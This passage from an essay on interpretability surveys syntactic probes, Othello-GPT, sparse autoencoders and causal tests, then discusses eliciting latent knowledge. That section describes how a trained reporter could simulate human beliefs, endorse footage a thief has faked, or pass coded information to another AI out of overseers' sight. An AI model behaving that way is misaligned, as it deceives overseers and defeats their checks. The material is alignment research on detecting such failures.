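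However, all 13 models process text from left to right, so they compute the vector for "what" before processing the rest of the question. That vector is the same in all three questions and can't contain information about which verb "what" belongs to. Any difference in distance must therefore come from the pronoun's vector. In UD's trees, "him" is one link below the root and "he" is two links below it. If the probe places "what" just below the root by default, as in "What did she eat?", then "he" will be farther from "what" than "him" will. This explanation also predicts little difference between the infinitival question and the baseline. The observed difference was indeed weak, with a median near zero or slightly negative in three models.

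Patching doesn't settle the question either. If the model represents "him" as the object of "expect", replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think" could make "him" look more like the subject of the lower verb. "Him" would then move closer to "eat" and farther from "what", which the phase account also predicts.

Chen and Chin's experiments are therefore good evidence that the models represent the pronoun differently after "think" and "expect", but not yet good evidence that UD leaves this difference out. To test that, researchers could train new probes on trees in which "him" depends on "eat". If the difference remained, the training distances could no longer explain it. Researchers could also run Kennedy's sentences on the same 13 models, because the UD trees for those sentences are identical.

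Even when the distances are truly equal, this approach can also miss a distinction that the model encodes. The probe keeps only the parts of a vector that help to predict UD distances, so it would discard a distinction encoded in any other part. And someone has to suspect the distinction beforehand to choose the sentences.

### Other labels for the same board

The game Othello provides a clearer example of a mismatch because the correct description of the board is not in dispute. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

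Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. The model's most likely next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases. The researchers also trained a model without any games that began with C5, which make up about a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it had learned more than a list of games.

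To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Small neural networks used as probes got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

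In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained model but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy of each probe.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
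| Neural network | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can easily translate between the two sets of labels, but the translation is not linear. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white, and no linear map can compute this product from m and t.

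This also explains why the linear probe for colours reached only about 75 per cent accuracy. On average, about 53 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would be right about those 53 per cent and about half of the other 47, or roughly 76 per cent.

The neural-network probe could learn the product, so it scored well even with the colour labels. Someone using only that probe might have concluded that the model represents black and white discs the way people do. The weaker probe revealed the mismatch, but its low score did not show which labels would work better.

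Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for "mine" and "yours" beyond the probe's scores. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between moves, attend only to every second move and thus to one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues also added the direction the probe had learned for "mine" or "yours" to the model's internal states, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when the researchers left the internal states unchanged.

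*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the relative labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A model that used black and white would need a separate set of rules for each colour or have to convert the colours at every turn. Although this makes the relative labels the obvious choice in hindsight, the original researchers did not try them. Nanda and colleagues see this omission as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

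A linear fit may not identify a model's true categories. Suppose a network contained a neuron whose value was the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe would recover squared distance perfectly but distance poorly. Newton's law of gravity uses the square, so squared distance could be the more natural quantity for a network that computes gravity. The structural probe for syntax involves a similar choice between plain and squared distances.

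The board doesn't explain everything the model does, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. The probe's accuracy also fell towards the end of the game. When few squares are empty, the model may be able to use a simpler rule that doesn't need the whole board. Changing the board representation still affected its predictions late in the game, so the model probably uses more than one method.

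Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the model represents the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The results for late positions suggest that this is only approximately true. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the experiments to seven kinds of model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

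Othello is an easy case for this method because there are only a few sensible ways to describe a disc. In areas without a ready-made alternative like SUD, researchers would have to invent candidate labels. The more labels they try, the more likely one is to fit by chance, so they would need to test the best-fitting one on new data.

### Features without labels

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without guessing labels first. This small network rewrites a model's internal state as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the original state from those features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property of the text.

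*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives a standard version. For an internal state x, the features f(x) and the reconstruction x̂ are

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the features, so it favors using few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term uses human labels. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the features too weak, which harms the reconstruction. Researchers have developed variants to deal with this.

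The paper uses such autoencoders, trained on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and reports that each model shares representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages. If so, the models generalise in a way that a probe trained on one language's treebank is not designed to find.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the distinction between singular and plural. Its autoencoders keep only the strongest features for each word instead of penalising their total size. Some features then stop being used, so training includes a periodic step to revive them. One of the paper's examples is "one deer". "Deer" has the same form in the singular and the plural, so a feature for the singular on that word would have to come from "one". The paper describes a symbol on "deer" that "perhaps denotes the grammatical singular".

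That caution is appropriate, because training produces numbered features and people have to work out what they mean. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that researchers did not know to look for, and it defines a concept by a description in ordinary language. The description can reintroduce the researcher's own categories. Suppose a feature is active on "has", "from" and "whether". A researcher who works with UD might call it a feature for function words, while one who works with SUD might describe it as one for heads with a grammatical role. The examples alone would not show which description is better.

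A low match between a model's features and known concepts is ambiguous in the same way as a low probe score. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested autoencoders against concepts that combine a word with its position in the sentence, such as "actor" as the subject or "see" as the verb. For each concept, it measured how often a feature was more active on sentences with the concept than on those without it. Ordinary autoencoders matched the concepts less well than ones trained to match them, which is unsurprising, according to the paper, because the ordinary ones had no guidance on which features to learn. But their lower match could mean either that they missed the concepts or that they divided the sentences in another reasonable way. The paper also notes that researchers still disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work.

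An autoencoder of this kind has a more basic limitation for identifying heads, because it normally analyses the vector for one word at a time, while a dependency is a relation between two words. It might find a feature for auxiliaries and another for verbs that follow them, but neither would show whether the model treats "has" as the head of "chased" or "chased" as the head of "has". To find that out, a researcher would have to study how the model combines information from the two words.

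## How to tell a different but sound structure from an artefact

When a model scores badly on a probing test, a researcher can always reply that the model is right in its own terms. This reply is useful only if the researcher also names the structure the model has instead. Saying that the model has "some other analysis of this sentence" is too vague to test, but a researcher can test the claim that the model attaches every subject to its auxiliary, as SUD does. The three marks of a valid ontology provide the tests, which are whether the structure is consistent, whether it generalises, and whether altering it changes the model's behaviour.

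### Stability across layers, probes and training runs

If a model treats similar cases alike, a test's result should not depend heavily on which layer or probe the tester chose. Testers often report only the layer where an effect is strongest, but the more layers a model has, the more likely it is that one of them could show a strong effect by chance. Chen and Chin avoided this problem in their experiments on embedded clauses by reporting the share of layers at which each effect held. For one of their word pairs, the effects of the two types of clause peaked at different layers in all 13 models, so no single layer would have shown both effects at their strongest.

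Some variation between layers is normal, because a network computes its later states from its earlier ones. In the models that Agarwal and colleagues probed, UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers. In the largest T5 model they tested, most layers scored low, but the best scored above 70 per cent. A structure found in several neighbouring layers is more believable than one found in a single layer. By this standard, BERT's average advantage for UD over SUD is more believable than its tendency towards SUD in Basque, which appeared mostly in layers where probes recover less.

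Agreement between probes is a further check, but similar probes can share a fault. Agarwal and colleagues used three probes whose scores on the same sentences correlated well. All three measured distances between linearly transformed vectors and were trained on UD trees, so they would probably all have missed a non-UD structure. Switching from the structural probe to the parser UDify, a larger change of method, made UD's advantage over SUD disappear, although UDify also retrains BERT.

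Retraining the language model itself is the most demanding check of stability. Training starts from random weights, so a second run gives different internal states even when the predictions are much the same. If the same links appear in run after run, something in the text or in the network's design favours them. Links that appear in only one run may be an accident of that run, or several sound structures may suit the task and each run produces one of them. For example, one run might attach subjects to auxiliaries and another to main verbs. The tester would then have to show that each run is internally consistent. No published study seems to have retrained a language model to see whether its fit with UD or SUD stays the same.

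### What a probe can learn without finding structure

A valid category should fit sentences that weren't used to find it. Holding back some sentences for testing isn't enough, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. For instance, a large probe can memorise that "room" is usually a noun without using anything the model computed from context.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for artefacts in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, each word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "room" might always belong to class 7. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose two probes identify parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy, but one also learns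 90 per cent of the random labels and the other only 60 per cent. Their selectivity is 5 and 35 points, so the second probe's result is much better evidence about the model. Agarwal and colleagues cite this work for the finding that linear probes are highly selective, which is a good reason to use them for syntax.

A selective probe can still find the right tree from the meanings of the words. Dogs chase cats, so a probe could predict that "dog" and "cat" both belong with "chased" without any information about the sentence's structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, measured how much meaning helps probes. In the test sentences of the UD English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, wherever they could, with invented words of the same grammatical form. "I enjoyed your presentations very much" became "I povicated your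 briticists very much". The gold tree stays the same, and the word endings and function words still show the structure.

They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on ordinary and nonsense sentences. The UUAS of one probe, the simple parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, the parser still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that had only context-free word vectors and word positions.

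The other was the structural probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and gold distances. The baseline predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length without using the words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that existing probes do not isolate syntax, but they draw no conclusion about the models. A probe fitted to the vectors of ordinary words may transfer badly to those of invented words, even if the model has analysed the sentence correctly. The 15-point drop therefore combines the effects of lost meaning and unfamiliar input. Training the probes on nonsense sentences as well would help separate these effects, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words.

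They also point out that undirected trees are easy to predict. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can do fairly well by learning which ones are common. With directions and UD's labels, there are just over a billion possible trees.

The same nonsense sentences could help compare UD with SUD. UD's link between "chased" and "room" is probably easier to guess from meaning than SUD's link between "chased" and "from". If part of UD's advantage comes from meaning, it should shrink on nonsense sentences, which keep their function words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only UD trees, so their figures don't show whether it does.

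Testing a probe on a construction it has never seen is stricter than testing it on new sentences with familiar constructions. A tester could train one probe on UD trees and another on SUD trees, using sentences with "will" but none with "has", and then test both on "The dog has barked". If the model treats auxiliaries as a single category, the probe whose scheme is closer to the model's own structure should be more accurate on the new construction.

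A similar test could check whether a model uses the same categories across languages. Kulmizev and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their 13 languages. UD's advantage recurred in most of them, but each probe could have found a different set of categories. For evidence of shared categories, a probe trained on one language, such as English, would need to work on another, such as Swedish, without further training.

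### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

A probe can also recover a structure that the model does not use. If models use the structure that syntactic probes recover, one might expect models with higher probe scores to be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were decoders, such as Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, and the others included RoBERTa and T5.

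They measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. A pair might contrast "The dogs have barked" with "The dogs has barked". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

The researchers trained three probes for each model: the structural probe, a variant called the orthogonal probe, and a head-word probe, which predicts each word's head. The training data were newspaper sentences with UD trees from an automatic parser. The researchers then ran the probes on the acceptable BLiMP sentences and compared the models' probe scores with their BLiMP accuracy.

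| Probe | BLiMP gain for 10 more points of probe score | Variation between models explained |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1.3 points | 5% |
| Orthogonal | 1.3 points | 4% |
| Head-word | 0.0 points | none |

None of the three gains was statistically significant. Models with higher probe scores did no better on subject–verb agreement, where one would expect structure to matter a great deal. Probe scores were significantly related to performance only for the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, and only for two of the probes.

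Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result because of a control experiment. Models with better internal states in general might do well on both tests, without any special contribution from syntax, so the researchers trained another probe to predict how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in a set of context-free word vectors. These distances have nothing to do with sentence structure, yet the control probe's score significantly predicted BLiMP accuracy on irregular word forms. Because the study made so many comparisons, an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

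A score for the whole tree might hide the one link that matters, such as the link between subject and verb in a test of agreement, so the researchers also checked whether the probe found that link. In three of four difficult sets of sentence pairs, for most models, the probe finding the link and the model getting the pair right either both happened or both failed to happen only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. If a probe finds the link in half the sentences, its results would match the model's 50 per cent of the time even if the two were unrelated.

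They also compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on those they got wrong.

This is strong evidence against using a probe score to measure a model's grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the models don't use the structure. The models' overall BLiMP scores were fairly similar, so there was little variation for a probe score to predict. All the probes also learned UD trees, which don't link a subject directly to the auxiliary that agrees with it. A probe trained on SUD trees, which include that link, might find the structure that matters for agreement. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with SUD trees, although that would only require converting the training data.

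A more direct test is to alter the structure inside a model and see whether its predictions change accordingly. Agarwal and colleagues describe an early attempt, *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), which altered a model's vectors to erase information that a probe had identified. This could change the model's behaviour predictably, but the effects were not robust across models or probes. Chen and Chin's patching experiment changed later internal states but did not establish the effect on the model's output.

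### Why causal tests need controls too

An intervention can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Many researchers use a framework called causal abstraction to show that a network follows a particular algorithm. They write down an algorithm with a hidden variable, such as whether the subject is plural. They then use activation patching to replace part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

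A variable rarely sits in a single neuron, so researchers usually learn an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the internal state h in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that should hold the variable and translate the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_first), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_second))

The significance of a successful swap depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the map φ. One assumption is that different inputs always lead to different internal states. Each state then identifies its input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that makes the network give the required output, whatever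 method the network itself uses.

They also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In their language task, a model reads about Juana and Kristi and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Linear maps were more informative because they came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, although they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. The problem also showed up when the learned maps failed on sentences with names that were not in their training data.

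Linear maps can also make a false hypothesis look correct. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that English verbs are singular after a man and plural after a woman, so that "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". The researchers learned a linear map for Pythia-1B, a small language model that handles ordinary number agreement well. When they used the map to swap the subject's gender, the verb's number tended to change too.

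A simplified example with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and that the model predicts a plural verb when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 in both sentences. We can rewrite the state as u = g and v = n − g, which gives n = u + v. For the man, u is −1 and v is 0. If we replace u with the woman's value, 1, and translate back, n becomes 1 and the model predicts "are". The prediction changes even though the model never used gender to choose the verb, because the map connected g, which distinguishes the inputs, to n, which determines the output. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature.

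Parasite features can also support a plausible-sounding hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy, and one hypothesis, taken from an existing benchmark, was that a model might do this with a variable for carrying the one. If so, switching that variable off should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and the researchers learned a map that produced such changes.

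Two further checks gave evidence against the carry variable. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy was still 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent after removing two random dimensions. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, whereas a carry should change them only by ten. The removal test is not conclusive on its own, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

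The geometry of the internal states also helped to distinguish the cases. For ordinary number agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects could align with the direction that steers the verb. In the parasitic cases, the two directions were perpendicular.

False hypotheses can serve as controls for causal tests, much as random labels do for probes. A researcher who claims that a model attaches "dog" to "has" could run the same causal test on a link that no annotation scheme proposes, such as "dog" to "from". If the test supports that link too, it is weak evidence for the first.

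More than one explanation can pass the test even when nothing is wrong with the map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where only one input is true.

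One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to test every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that could compute XOR on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched. Both algorithms had matches that passed the intervention tests perfectly, 159 in total.

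The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This offers some hope for language models, which do many things with the same weights. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest explanations are also not unique in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

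A successful causal test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has some structure of the proposed kind than that it has the proposed structure and not a rival one. To choose between UD and SUD, researchers need an intervention for which the two predict different results.

### Quine's rival grammars

Méloux and colleagues compare their result to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Linguists and philosophers had a similar dispute about grammar decades earlier. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined Danish schoolboys learning English, half from one system of rules and half from another. Both systems allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike, so each system fits the speech of all the boys but guides only the half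 who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides only speakers who know it and can state it. The speech of native English speakers also fits both systems, but neither system guides them, apart from what they remember from school.

Quine was criticising Noam Chomsky's view that one system unconsciously guides native speakers even when several grammars allow the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. UD and SUD disagree in a similar way about whether "chased the cat from the room" is a unit. If both grammars allow the same sentences, linguists can't choose between them by asking which sentences are acceptable. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help either, because linguists don't yet know what would make an answer true.

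Quine left open the possibility that evidence could decide the matter. The article calls for a criterion linked to observable behaviour, and suggests looking at which transformations or inferences speakers accept. The ellipsis in "and the puppy has too", which critics of UD cite in support of SUD's unit, is plausibly evidence of this kind.

Chomsky replied, in *Rules and Representations* (1980) and elsewhere, that this is the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. In any science, more than one theory can fit the available data, and physicists don't conclude that there is no fact for their theories to describe. Higginbotham (1982), in *Noam Chomsky's Linguistic Theory*, explains that for this position to hold, the claim that a speaker has a particular grammar must be true or false as a description of the speaker's cognitive state, even if nobody can yet say which.

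In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, which is not a reply to Quine's article, Chomsky (2007) says that linguists study structures rather than strings of words because the structures are what connect to thought and to speech. He adds that evidence about these structures can come from language acquisition, language loss after brain damage, neuroscience or "in fact any source". The dispute is still open. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues against what he describes as a consensus that Chomsky answered Quine.

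Chomsky's side of the argument can draw on more evidence when a model's internals are accessible. Researchers can read and change any internal state of an open-weight model, which they cannot do with a human speaker. Quine called guiding "a matter of cause and effect", and interventions test cause and effect. Two models might accept exactly the same sentences, though one gets agreement right by passing information directly from "dog" to "has" and the other passes it through "chased". (The second would have to read in both directions, as BERT does, because "chased" comes after "has".) Blocking the route through "chased" would spoil agreement only in the second model, so an intervention could reveal a difference that ordinary behaviour does not.

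Quine's test for whether a rule guides a speaker is whether the speaker can state it. The test is of little use here because a current language model was probably trained on the guidelines of both UD and SUD and could reproduce either set of rules.

The argument is weaker here, but it still applies. Méloux and colleagues had complete access to their networks, and incompatible algorithms still passed the tests. Quine's demand for a criterion also remains, because someone who asks whether a model makes "has" the head must first say what difference that would make inside the model. Some disagreements between UD and SUD may make no difference there. Reversing the link between "has" and "chased" loses no information, and it is hard to say what a network would do differently as a result. It is easier to test the route from "dog" to "has", or the order in which the auxiliaries in "would have chased"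 combine, which SUD records and UD leaves out.

### A procedure for UD and SUD

Anyone who suspects that a low score hides a sound structure can run the tests above in order of effort, starting with those that take the least.

1. Name the rival structure and score the model against it. Kulmizev and colleagues did this for SUD with BERT and ELMo, but nobody seems to have done it with current decoders.
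2. Look for explanations in the probe, using random labels, untrained models and nonsense sentences. Researchers have used all three to check probes for a single scheme, but apparently not to compare UD with SUD. The comparison also needs trees of equal height, which nobody has provided.
3. Repeat the test with other layers, probes and training runs. Kulmizev and colleagues varied the layer and the method, but the check across training runs is still missing.
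4. Try the probes on constructions and languages that were absent from their training data. This has yet to happen for UD and SUD.
5. Find a case where the two structures predict different behaviour, alter the relevant internal state, and see which prediction holds. Run the same intervention for a structure that the model almost certainly lacks. No published experiment seems to have done this for UD and SUD.
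6. If both structures pass, find out whether one converts into the other. UD and SUD mostly do, so for the links that convert without loss, a tester can use either scheme and report the results in both.

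## What an overseer can learn when the model's categories differ

A program can convert a SUD tree to UD, but an overseer who wants to know whether an AI system's plan is safe or its answer true has no program that converts the system's categories into human ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this a central problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Latent knowledge is information that a model has worked out but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

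### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault with a diamond in it. The system's central part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, and the predicted footage would look fine. But predicting that footage correctly probably required inferring that the picture would be there, so the predictor's internal states should contain information that isn't visible in the footage.

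Developers could try to extract this information with a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" A reporter does much the same job as a probe but answers in ordinary language. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

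This training could produce either of two different reporters. A direct translator works from the predictor's categories. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether a person would call that place "in the room". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

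People answer correctly in the simple cases, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss, and the data don't favour either one. If people make even a few mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistakes and the translator doesn't. When the thief fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is not in the room, and the simulator answers that it is.

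### Counterexamples to better training

Christiano and colleagues test solutions with a game in which a builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a simulator. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because the researchers want a method that works however training shapes the model. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

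One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observers overlook. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get this case wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks for all hundred. That reporter would detect the tricks a person could devise but miss one that relied on undiscovered physics.

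AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but perhaps not enough, since training a network may uncover a fact with less computation than any research process people could follow. A bolder proposal is for people to adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. This could fail because of ontology mismatch, where the best model has no counterpart for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use the model to predict footage, but they wouldn't know how to label anything else.

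The builder can also penalise something about the reporter other than its answers.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the translation is more complex than the human model |
| Computation | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | Working out what a person would believe may also be quick |
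| Use of late stages of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished footage | After tampering, what people will believe may be clear before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation fits only one predictor | A simulator could check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | A simulator judges each case separately | A simulator could learn to look consistent |

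Christiano and colleagues thought the counterexample about computation left much more hope than the earlier ones, and they called their argument about consistency "very far from watertight".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, most of which explored approaches ARC had also considered. Some would reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal states. This would favor a translator, which can distinguish two situations that produce the same footage, over a simulator, which gives the same answer for both. But a reporter could also earn the reward by using the internal states as random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. Other proposals would reward answers that help a second AI system with a task. A reporter could then pass coded information to that system in its answers to questions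 people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that simulates the evaluation could earn the same feedback as an honest one. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a set of measurements. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can't observe it, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. Correct feedback can still encourage honest answers under certain conditions.

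The theorem rules out only certainty, so training could still usually produce honest systems. It also does not rule out strategies that examine internal states as well as behaviour.

### What a mismatch could look like

The standard example of ontology mismatch is an AI that represents atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but don't think it very likely. A model could also use broader categories than ours, and predict a society's future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where much of what the model computes doesn't correspond to any category a person would recognise.

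They were very unsure how much this matters. They thought finding the right correspondence could be 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent. They also expected models to cause other problems, such as developing goals of their own.

They also restrict the problem to plain questions about concrete things, and count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model knew the right one. They have no formal definition of knowing, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the diamond and improves the model's predictions. This is close to the requirement that a valid ontology play a causal part in the model's processing.

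### Interpretations that make the teacher right

Another objection applies even if training always produces a translator. A translator needs a dictionary that connects human words to the predictor's internal states, and the only check on the dictionary is whether the resulting answers match the teacher's. In logic, a consistent set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make every sentence true. Training could therefore produce a dictionary that connects "diamond" to whatever states make the teacher's answers true. The reporter would translate faithfully by that dictionary, but its answers about new cases could be useless.

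Checking a dictionary against the teacher's answers can leave its other answers unconstrained. Suppose the predictor's state consists of ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible states, and the teacher has answered "Is the diamond in the room?" for 500 of them. If the dictionary can connect the question to any yes-or-no function of the features, 2⁵²⁴ dictionaries agree with all 500 answers, one for each possible combination of answers for the other 524 states. Sutter and colleagues showed the same kind of freedom in causal tests that allow unrestricted alignment maps.

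Restricting the dictionary can rule out most arbitrary interpretations. If the question has to match a single feature or its opposite, only 20 candidates remain, and an unrelated feature has almost no chance of matching 500 varied answers by luck. But the restriction doesn't remove a feature for "the camera shows a diamond", which matches the teacher's answers for reasons other than luck. It could also exclude the correct translation, if that translation is complicated.

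Another reply is that an interpretation should also fit how the internal states interact and how they arose during training, much as the history of a name helps determine what it refers to. The interpretation could then be checked against more than the teacher's judgments, but only if someone can first identify those interactions.

### From heads to deception

Most of these difficulties don't arise in syntax. The table compares deciding which word is the head with deciding whether a statement is deceptive.

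| | Heads | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Human schemes | UD and SUD, both with written rules and treebanks | No comparable pair of schemes |
| The model's scheme | Unknown, with two ready candidates | Unknown, and testers have to invent candidates |
| Translation | A program converts most links | None available |
| Where the categories give different answers | In most ordinary sentences | Often only in unusual or difficult cases |
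| Checking a label | Someone who knows the rules can read the sentence | May require facts that the overseer lacks |
| Cost of a mistake | A misleading score | The overseer may trust a dishonest system |

Where the categories differ may matter most. UD and SUD disagree about so many words that a tester who compared a model's tree with both would soon notice which one it resembled. But what is true differs from what people believe only where people are wrong. Human labels are least reliable in those cases, and people generally don't know which cases they are.

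The definition of a category such as harm affects which of a system's actions an overseer would stop. For example, it matters whether harm includes offence, or a small risk to many people. The choice of head doesn't raise this problem, because the same thing happened to the cat whether "has" or "chased" is the head. An overseer can't settle the definition of harm by reporting results under both definitions, because the system will either carry out the action or not.

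Syntax can be harder than this comparison suggests, because the conversion program doesn't help if a model uses neither UD nor SUD.

### An invented example

Suppose, in an invented example with invented figures, that a model has an internal category for "readers would accept this" but none for "this is true". A researcher trains a truth probe on 1,000 statements, of which readers would judge 950 correctly. On a set of harder questions, readers would be right only 60 per cent of the time. The table compares what a probe would score if it read this model's category perfectly with what a probe would score if it read truth perfectly from another model.

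| Statements | Labels | Probe that reads acceptance | Probe that reads truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Correct | 95% | 100% |
| Training | Readers' judgements | 100% | 95% |
| Harder | Correct | 60% | 100% |
| Harder | Readers' judgements | 100% | 60% |

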